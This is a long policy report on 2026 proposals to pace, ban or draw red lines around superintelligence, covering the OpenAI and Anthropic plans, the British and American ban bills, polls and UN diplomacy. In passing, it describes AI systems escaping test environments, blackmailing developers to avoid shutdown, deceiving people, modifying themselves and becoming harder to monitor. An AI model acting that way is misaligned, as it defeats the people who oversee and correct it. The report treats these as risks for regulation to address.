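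Altman and Brockman suggest measuring models by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A score of ten means, roughly, that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", but it isn't obvious how the score would show how far a model surpassed people. For the first threshold, they would ask whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, because OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

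The idea came partly from Pachocki, one of the signatories of the Global Call. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), he had published an essay on 22 November asking developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring had to improve before they passed each threshold. OpenAI has since published its own perplexity scores over time. Because it regards these scores as commercially sensitive, publishing them is a small but real step towards a shared measure.

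Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't. OpenAI was more specific three years earlier. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), its leaders suggested that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most advanced projects, and that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI ability grew each year.

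OpenAI has become stricter in another respect. In November 2025 the company said that nobody should "deploy" superintelligence without being able to align and control it (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). A year later Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather "never build" superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Unlike a limit on deployment, a limit on building also covers a system that escapes before release.

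### How pacing differs from a ban and from red lines

| | Statement on Superintelligence | Global Call | Amodei, 30 November | OpenAI, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic approach | No superintelligence for now | No crossing of agreed lines | Continue, but more slowly | Continue up to a ceiling that can rise |
| What permits the next step | Scientific consensus and public support | Nothing; the lines are permanent | A wait, plus safety that matches ability | Proof of sufficient safeguards |
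| Who decides | Nobody named | Governments, by treaty | Government agencies, under American law | Nobody named |
| Figures | None | None yet | 60–90 days; thresholds left to an agency | None |

OpenAI's ceiling closely resembles a conditional prohibition. Both bar developers from going beyond a certain level until they have met a safety condition, and a strict enough ceiling would keep everyone below superintelligence for as long as the statement's ban would. But the ban stays in force if scientists never reach a consensus, whereas development continues without a ceiling if laboratories never agree on a threshold.

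The statement's signatories make strong public support a condition for building superintelligence, while Altman and Brockman write only that society must eventually decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In his post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says that monitoring and alignment will limit progress in the near term and that society will have to make its decision "soon", but he proposes no way for society to refuse.

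Amodei's proposals are closer to the red-lines campaign, at least in the version that the Beijing scientists worked out in Venice. Both would have independent testers examine dangerous models and let a national authority act on the results. Amodei is stricter about timing because he would let the authorities stop training and internal use as well as release, while the Venice signatories left approval before further training optional.

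Amodei is more permissive about self-improvement than the Beijing scientists, whose red line would forbid any system able to improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is almost exactly what he means by full recursive self-improvement. He says he wants to prevent it too, but a waiting period alone would only postpone it. After the wait, other rules would have to make sure that people were still involved.

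The campaigns' proposals also cover more countries. The Global Call's organisers want governments to start with an international agreement, while Amodei would start with companies and American law. He considers an agreement with China desirable but doubtful.

### "We Must Regulate My Competition"

Critics accuse Amodei of using safety arguments to protect his business. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary on HotAir, reprints a joke that retitles his essay "We Must Regulate My Competition". It argues that the AI safety movement grew up around Anthropic's founders and funders, so outside auditing would put the company's friends in charge of its rivals.

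Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has a related objection. Freedom Bunker reports that he thinks rules aimed at the few laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

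Anthropic certainly has an interest. It listed on the stock exchange on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors apparently didn't think caution would cost the company much, although Amodei's essay also contained good news for them about how much software Claude was writing.

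But a company that only wanted protection would usually ask for a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded companies that complied from lawsuits. Amodei, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that a federal law should set a minimum that states can go beyond, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from liability for harm. His proposed rules would also exempt smaller developers. This doesn't fully answer Le Pogam, because a small company that grew large would then have to follow rules that its established rivals had helped to write.

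Amodei's good intentions are not enough to answer the complaint about auditors. METR, which he names as a possible evaluator, has examined Anthropic's internal data and published its estimate of how much faster the company's models are improving. A safety campaigner would find the estimate alarming, but an investor might find it attractive, so publishing it doesn't show whether METR would publish something that hurt the company. The suspicion would be weaker if government chose and paid the evaluators, which Amodei's provision for licensed testers allows but doesn't require.

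OpenAI also has an interest in shared standards. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and the standards would similarly hold back its rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company with this interest may still be right that everyone should slow down.

### Who would enforce it?

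A ceiling that no one enforces depends on the laboratories' willingness to follow it. Altman has called OpenAI's proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details will matter a lot. This is a fair defence of a first proposal, and the Statement on Superintelligence is no more detailed. But OpenAI knows where its own models stand on the scale it recommends, so it could have suggested an initial number.

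Amodei's proposals address more of the criticism because they would let public authorities block models. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he cites aviation and medicines as industries where compliance is compulsory. Until Congress passes such a law, the public has to rely on the voluntary measures, which some people already doubt.

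Mowshowitz supports several of the five principles but worries that companies could satisfy them only on paper. He thinks a company could easily game a risk report. He says Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law while continuing to use its Responsible Scaling Policy in practice. He also says the laboratories let embedded evaluators in but haven't given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. If he's right, the part of the plan that Anthropic called the key to verification is already weaker in practice. The bank supervisors whom Amodei holds up as a model have legal powers.

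The forecasters at the AI Futures Project argue that the American government could already require companies to pace development, with little preparation and without waiting for Congress. A reader of their blog replied that no law allows anyone to do this. The administration's own policy supports the reader's view, since Trump's June order kept testing voluntary and ruled out any reading of it as authority to require a licence.

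### Slowing without stopping

Supporters of a ban say that all this would still lead to superintelligence. Casar responded to Amodei's essay the same evening, saying that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and that he and Sanders had a bill to do it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The article also reports that safety experts think Amodei's proposals wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances.

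Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument about authoritarian states also counts against pacing. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that a six-week delay is therefore substantial. Yet he hopes slowing down will give safety work "an extra year or two". If the Americans alone slowed down by that much, Chinese developers would probably catch up before the time ran out. So his plan needs either an agreement with China or export controls tight enough to slow Chinese developers by about as much. He supports tighter controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data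 centres. If such controls could make a two-year slowdown safe, they would also make a two-year pause much more feasible than he allows.

Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does and that the danger from China is manageable. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition is about China. If Amodei would accept such a pause, he differs from the statement's supporters mainly about what governments can achieve; otherwise, he disagrees with them about how dangerous the technology is, and even a treaty with perfect inspections would not change his mind.

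Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still object, because Amodei believes that careful engineering can make AI safe. Mowshowitz finds that the essay does not explain why Amodei believes this, or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong and then stop. Anthropic's older policy gave a partial answer, since it called for a pause if safeguards were inadequate. Since the policy was revised in February 2026, Amodei's promise to stop has depended mostly on what he and his colleagues come to believe.

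## Will legislatures ban superintelligence? Bills in Britain and the United States

In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills to outlaw superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September, and Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on 23 and 24 September. Casar's bill was still in committee in November. Neither bill is law, and neither had much chance of becoming law soon, but they are useful for judging the case for prohibition. Legislators drafting a ban have to settle questions that the Statement on Superintelligence leaves open, including who enforces the ban and what happens to people who break it.

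### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill and had a draft by May 2026, so the version Sobel introduced may differ in detail. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can get round, subvert or disable the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police.

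ControlAI's definition is very different from that of the Statement on Superintelligence, which compares AI with people task by task. Under ControlAI's definition, a system that outperformed every scientist wouldn't count as superintelligence if it couldn't defeat the authorities, but a system good at little except breaking into military and police networks might. The definition suits Lord Browne and Lord Hunt's security argument. One supporter of the bill, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

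A court could apply the definition to a finished system, but Miotti argues that by then it would be too late, so most of the draft deals with what would come before a superintelligence. ControlAI lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, persuading people to commit seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it with no more than nominal human involvement, so a tool that helps a human hacker doesn't count. Anyone who set out to materially improve one of these skills would commit the same offence as someone who set out to build a superintelligence.

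A developer could also commit the offence without meaning to. If a model became materially better at one of the skills, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence, and then ask whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have gone ahead. The Home Secretary would have to make rules about precautions, such as filtering training data and not rewarding a model for hacking. A developer who broke those rules would usually count as reckless.

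That could cover a lot of ordinary work, because general-purpose models acquire abilities together. A model that gets better at programming will probably also get better at breaking into computers. The drafters expected this kind of overlap, since they want the rules to cover other abilities that carry over to the four skills. Although their draft contains no general pause or compute threshold, a company that trained a new frontier model in Britain might find it very hard to comply.

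A company charged with deliberately developing a superintelligence couldn't defend itself by showing that it expected benefits or had followed its own safety code, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A judge could still take the company's precautions into account in sentencing.

The draft would also outlaw automated AI research, in which an AI system sets or strongly influences the goals, designs or methods, unless a person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The Beijing scientists didn't specify when people had to approve an AI's self-improvement. ControlAI's version is clearer, though a person could still approve an AI's plans without reviewing them properly.

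The Home Secretary would enforce these rules, and could delegate the work to another public authority. Suppliers chosen by the Home Secretary would have to record who uses their computing power, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems without the developer watching, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests. If a system's precursor skills posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could order its developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no law.

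The maximum penalty for an individual would be life in prison. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is more. A court would normally have to order the model destroyed, along with the data, code and hardware behind it. The ban would also bind the British state, so the armed forces couldn't build a superintelligence either.

An offence would require a substantial part of the work to take place in Britain, but that could include organisational steps as well as computing. A laboratory that planned a training run in London might therefore be liable even if its chips were in America. The law would not cover a project wholly abroad. For those projects, ControlAI relies on a duty to negotiate. The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide ban, hold or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half-year, and report to Parliament annually on progress. A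 minister could meet these duties without persuading any other government, but the reports would show Parliament whether the minister had tried.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks before they introduced their bill. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. A system that only matches human performance is usually called AGI, not superintelligence. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the ban described in the summary would have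 covered a model that was already on sale.

The sponsors' release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher bar. It covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy humanity or take away its power, including by overthrowing the federal government. The first criterion is close to the Statement on Superintelligence, although the statement's signatories compare AI with *all* humans. The second is close to the British definition.

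The ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing a superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds owning and funding one. The ban would also cover systems that show what the sponsors call precursor characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three of these: helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. HK01 adds avoiding shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

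Four of the five Beijing red lines appear there in some form, and the fifth, on power seeking, resembles the part of the definition about disempowering humanity. The American bill therefore combines a ban on superintelligence with red lines for AI behaviour. The list of precursors would affect companies sooner than the ban.

The pause would affect them even sooner. Its compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Anthropic used in June for its much milder testing rules, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold during the pause, or deploy one that wasn't already on the market. Products already on sale could apparently stay there, but read literally, the ban on modifying them would block even changes that made them safer, unless the bill has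 an exception for repairs. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs.

The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. It has no fixed end date, so its length would depend heavily on the president, who would appoint the secretary. A president who disliked the law could end the pause quickly with weak rules, or accidentally prolong it by leaving the department understaffed.

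After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Trump refused to create such a licensing scheme in his June order. The department could also order companies to take a dangerous system offline, change it or disable it.

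Company decision-makers and outsiders who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry. The government could also punish a company by revoking its right to operate, dissolving it and seizing its assets, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

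The first announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presented it as a way to hold companies to their own promises. It quoted pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if safeguards fell short. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge, which helps the sponsors' argument.

The new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements banning superintelligence, and official US policy would be to prevent its development abroad, using export controls among other means. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory pause at home without such an agreement. Sanders answered by pointing to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is only partly fair,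 because Reagan didn't halt American weapons programmes before negotiating, which is roughly what the pause would require.

| | British bill (ControlAI's draft) | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI able to defeat the state's own authorities and so seriously damage national security | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Also banned | Improving four "precursor skills"; automated AI research without human approval at each stage | Systems with precursor characteristics, such as deceiving people or evading shutdown |
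| General pause | None | Until a new department has staff and rules |
| Compute threshold | None | 10²⁵ operations, adjusted yearly |
| Enforced by | Home Secretary | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Maximum penalty | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of turnover | 20 years in prison; for companies, dissolution |
| International duty | Seek a worldwide ban; ministerial meetings twice a year | Pursue agreements, allied coordination and export controls |
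| Introduced | 8 September 2026 | 23 September (S. 5493) and 24 September (H.R. 10538) |

Neither bill contains the Statement on Superintelligence's two conditions for lifting the ban. The American bill's sponsors call its ban permanent, but a legislature can repeal laws passed by an earlier one. The statement's signatories leave open who would decide when the ban should end. Under the bills, elected politicians would decide, and they could do so without any scientific consensus.

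### Why neither bill was expected to pass

Sobel introduced his bill as an ordinary MP, and such bills rarely become law unless the government gives them time in Parliament. ControlAI's draft also had errors, such as a penalty clause that refers to the wrong subsection.

The bill was part of a longer campaign among British lawmakers, which had already led to a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026. The campaign reached Canada in June, and ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. A bill can help such a campaign even if it doesn't pass, because legislators elsewhere can more easily base a law on its definition and list of offences than on a one-sentence statement.

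The American bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee, and was still in committee in early November. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the bill "long odds" in a Congress that had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes one of those milder bills, a bipartisan proposal from September 2025 that would require evaluations of models above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill. That bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and the page lists no action since.

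Trump was an even bigger obstacle. The day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, he told the United Nations that his administration would only "encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He meant AI in general, but he was still very unlikely to sign a bill that paused AI development.

Some opponents object to the substance. Daniel Castro, president of a technology-policy think tank in Washington, said in a statement published by ITIF (2026) that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake", because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. His phrase about banning advances describes the pause quite well, but it is too broad for the ban on superintelligence, which would leave most advances legal.

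Some people who share the sponsors' fears did not back the bill either. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. His group supported a bipartisan bill for an AI "kill switch", which according to the Office of Rep. Lieu would let regulators throttle, restrict, suspend or shut down a dangerous system, depending on how serious the threat was. ControlAI backed that bill too, so, like the red-lines campaign, it has support from both people who want a ban and people who don't. In September, ten House members from both parties urged the House leadership to speed up AI oversight bills already before the House, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

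### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next day Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona who had helped introduce the House bill, called for her party to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Sanders and Casar had asked for much the same before the election.

The new Democratic majority takes over in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Sanders intends to do so when the new Congress convenes, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then chair the committees and decide which bills get hearings, so supporters of a ban could, for the first time, make its opponents explain themselves in public and perhaps force a vote.

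A law is much less likely. Trump remains president until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote. Unless Trump changed his mind, a ban would need votes from many Republicans as well as nearly every Democrat.

It isn't clear that most Democrats want a ban. Several possible candidates for the presidency in 2028 rushed out AI plans in September. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, proposed regulation, and Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". These proposals are closer to what the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice, or what Amodei proposes now, than to the Sanders bill.

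Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Ansari's demands are three separate policies. The new majority could regulate the industry without pausing it, or pause it without a permanent ban. Rules on testing and shutdown seem the most likely to survive, since they have Republican supporters and the AI companies are asking for some rules themselves. If so, the bill's main effect could be to make those rules look moderate.

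### What the polls measure

Supporters of a ban often argue that the public is more willing than politicians to restrict superintelligence. Their best-known evidence is a national American poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin reported in the launch release that 64% of respondents thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

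Those are large majorities, but the release omits the question wording and the sample size, and the institute published the poll to promote its own campaign. The figures may still be right, but the exact percentages matter less than whether other pollsters find something similar with different questions.

Tegmark overstates the poll's results. He said in the release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that number appears to be everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo. It would include people who had no opinion and people who would happily see superintelligence built under modest rules. The relevant figure is the 64% who supported a conditional ban, which is smaller than the 73% who wanted regulation. Someone who wants developers to wait until scientists agree may well oppose a permanent prohibition, 20-year sentences for breaking it, or a halt to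 improvements in the products they use now.

Respondents might also favour waiting when they imagine everyone doing so, but hesitate if told that China might carry on. Their support might instead grow firmer if the question mentioned the Hugging Face attack, which happened after the institute's poll. A survey that mentioned both would show more about how support would hold up in a political fight than one that asked about superintelligence in the abstract.

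In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the rise. The Los Angeles Times article on the Sanders bill cites the poll as a sign of growing unease about AI, but people can worry about AI's environmental effects without worrying about superintelligence.

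In the midterms, communities across the United States voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to tracking that Tom's Hardware cited and Landes repeats. These votes are better evidence of public opinion than a poll because they had consequences. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. The results show that Americans will vote to restrict the AI industry when it causes them problems, but a ban on superintelligence would require them to give something up now to avoid a danger that many of them have never thought about.

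Sanders seems to see a way to join the two issues. Earlier in 2026 he and other lawmakers proposed a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed AI safety legislation, and their bill cited the Statement on Superintelligence. A limit on data centres would slow frontier development whatever its supporters' motives, and it already has support among voters. But people who only wanted lower electricity bills could stop supporting it once companies agreed to pay for their own power.

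### Signs of more than symbolic support

Politicians risk little by supporting a ban that has no chance of passing. A Republican co-sponsor in Congress would be stronger evidence of support, because a Republican would have to oppose Trump. Possible allies on the right outside Congress include Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence and attended a conference on AI in September where Sanders also appeared. His signature is much less useful to the sponsors than it looks if no Republican in Congress follows him.

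A recorded vote would also be useful evidence, especially on the pause, which would hurt American companies immediately. A legislator who voted for the permanent ban but against the pause would be giving up something that doesn't exist yet. In Britain, the equivalent would be the government adopting Sobel's bill or giving it parliamentary time. That would be weaker evidence than an American vote, because the largest developers are mostly American, so Britain would be giving up less.

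Funding would be a stronger sign that legislators are serious. Both bills need inspectors who understand frontier models well enough to test them, and a legislature could start hiring them before it agreed on any ban. Funding them wouldn't prove that legislators wanted a prohibition, because inspectors would also be useful for enforcing red lines or Amodei's thresholds. But if a parliament passed a ban and refused to fund the inspectors, the ban would be only symbolic.

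## Will governments agree on international red lines?

The signatories of the Global Call gave governments until 31 December 2026 to agree on red lines for AI and a way of enforcing them. By early December governments had not agreed on any, and no group of them had announced negotiations on a general treaty. Governments were also very unlikely to meet the organisers' more modest target, a UN resolution or ministerial statement that would start such negotiations.

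Missing the deadline proves little by itself, because fifteen months is a very short time to negotiate a treaty. Diplomats spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The progress governments made along each route the organisers had outlined matters more.

### From Delhi to Geneva

The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Those lines would have turned the companies' promise at Seoul into shared thresholds that governments could write into regulation and public purchasing. In its account of the months since the launch, Global Call for AI Red Lines lists a workshop in Delhi during the summit but no endorsement by any government. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

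Governments gave more support to the UN's new scientific panel, which the organisers wanted to publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and possible to check. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February by 117 votes to 2. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News (2026) reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel a major overreach by the UN and said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

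The panel published its first brief on 21 September. According to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the brief warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack. Aguirre's summary mentions no list of red lines. The panel's members serve for three years, so they still have time to write one, but not by the deadline. The vote is a useful measure of the American position, because the United States opposed a body that can only study AI, not regulate it.

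In July, governments met in Geneva for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. The organisers wanted the meeting to end with a document defining a set of red lines, but governments don't seem to have produced one. The leaders who called for control of frontier AI two months later cited no such list, though they would have had good reason to if one existed.

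### The call by Finland and Norway

On 21 September, as the General Assembly's annual high-level week began, a group of governments came the closest any had to agreeing on international red lines. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

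The signatories want mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

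The leaders' statement includes the beginnings of the verification and independent body that the Global Call's organisers want in a treaty. But the leaders don't prohibit any AI use or ability, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that they don't specify what thresholds would trigger a meeting. They also commit only to "explore", which is much less than agreeing to open negotiations.

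Setting up the institution first could still make sense because inspectors and evaluators take years to train, and governments could agree on the red lines while it hires. The risk is that they never give it any rules to enforce.

The statement's biggest weakness is that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it at the launch. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models. France's absence also casts doubt on the organisers' plan to have the G7, a group of rich democracies, carry the idea to larger groups. France holds the G7 presidency until 31 December and named AI safety as a priority in February, but Germany and Canada were the only G7 governments to sign in September. Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN the next day, so he may have objected to the wording or the sponsors more than to the aim.

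Campaigners complained that the leaders were too timid. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, said a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking. He thought prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

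He's right that governments don't need a treaty to prosecute a company whose AI breaks into someone's computers. But prosecutors can act only after the harm, and a fine for hacking doesn't stop a developer from building a system that can copy itself. Aguirre responded to the same delay by asking each country to act separately. He wanted every government to license AI systems before both development and release, halt work on the most dangerous abilities, and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from its market.

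### The rest of the Assembly's autumn

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian call. A few days earlier he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside climate change and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). In his farewell address to world leaders, he asked for "responsible pacing" of AI.

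At the Security Council, where Kratsios rejected a global regulator, China asked for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. According to the Russian site CNews (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the opposing position served attempts by "certain major powers" to keep their technological lead through monopoly. Fu presumably meant the United States. His speech suggests that Beijing sees an advantage in supporting international rules, but it would have been stronger evidence if he had also accepted a limit on Chinese developers.

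The Assembly was also considering a draft resolution on AI governance, though it bore little resemblance to what the red-lines campaign wants. On 25 November its Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States and the EU objected. Russia proposed the text with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to CNews, its thirteen points concern sharing technology with developing countries and preventing a few states or companies from monopolising AI. The sponsors excluded military uses. The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December.

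That vote is a bad sign for a General Assembly resolution on red lines. Many poorer countries care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it, and many Western governments won't support a text from Moscow. A resolution would have to reassure poorer countries that the rules wouldn't deny them access. Stubb and Støre seem to have understood this, since they asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to the benefits.

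### Türk's red lines and Britain's line in the sand

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, endorsed red lines more explicitly than any of the leaders who signed in September. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and asked "where is the action?" *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted agreement among the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains.

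This group is smaller than the UN's 193 members and better suited to the purpose, because it would include the countries that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Its members could enforce a rule by refusing to supply anyone who broke it. But the group would also have to include the United States and China, which is the same obstacle as before.

Türk's two examples of AI that is "too powerful" were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. Both are things a system has done, which makes them easier to recognise than the Beijing scientists' lines on what a system is able to do. But governments would learn that a system was too powerful only after it had escaped. Türk cannot make any state negotiate, and he said his office would also approach the companies directly.

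Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used similar language on 30 November. He told a committee of MPs that nations should "draw a line in the sand" and agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members, the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for it:

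- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Only the first of these comes near a red line, and even there Burnham sets an aim without naming anything developers may not build. The other three are ordinary regulation. His concern, though, was a system that builds its successors without human control, which the Beijing scientists would forbid. A compact that prohibited this would give the campaign one of its most important red lines. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may show whether Burnham has a prohibition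 in mind.

Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham is aiming for a signing at a summit in November 2027, almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline. The G20 normally adopts its texts by consensus, and both the United States and China are members. The AP report contrasts his plea with Trump's September post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A compact that Trump would sign would probably look a lot like the voluntary accord he signed with the companies. It's hard to see Burnham both strengthening his text and getting every member to sign it.

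### Did the named leaders support binding rules?

The campaign says that leaders "from China's Premier Li Qiang to US Vice President Vance and Pope Francis" have supported binding international guardrails. It quotes none of them, and their best-known statements support the claim to very different degrees.

In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis urged nations to adopt a binding international treaty on AI. The campaign presents him as an example of momentum since its launch, but he died in April 2025, five months before it began.

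Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and wanted countries to agree on a common framework for governing AI. He supported international governance but left open whether the framework would be binding.

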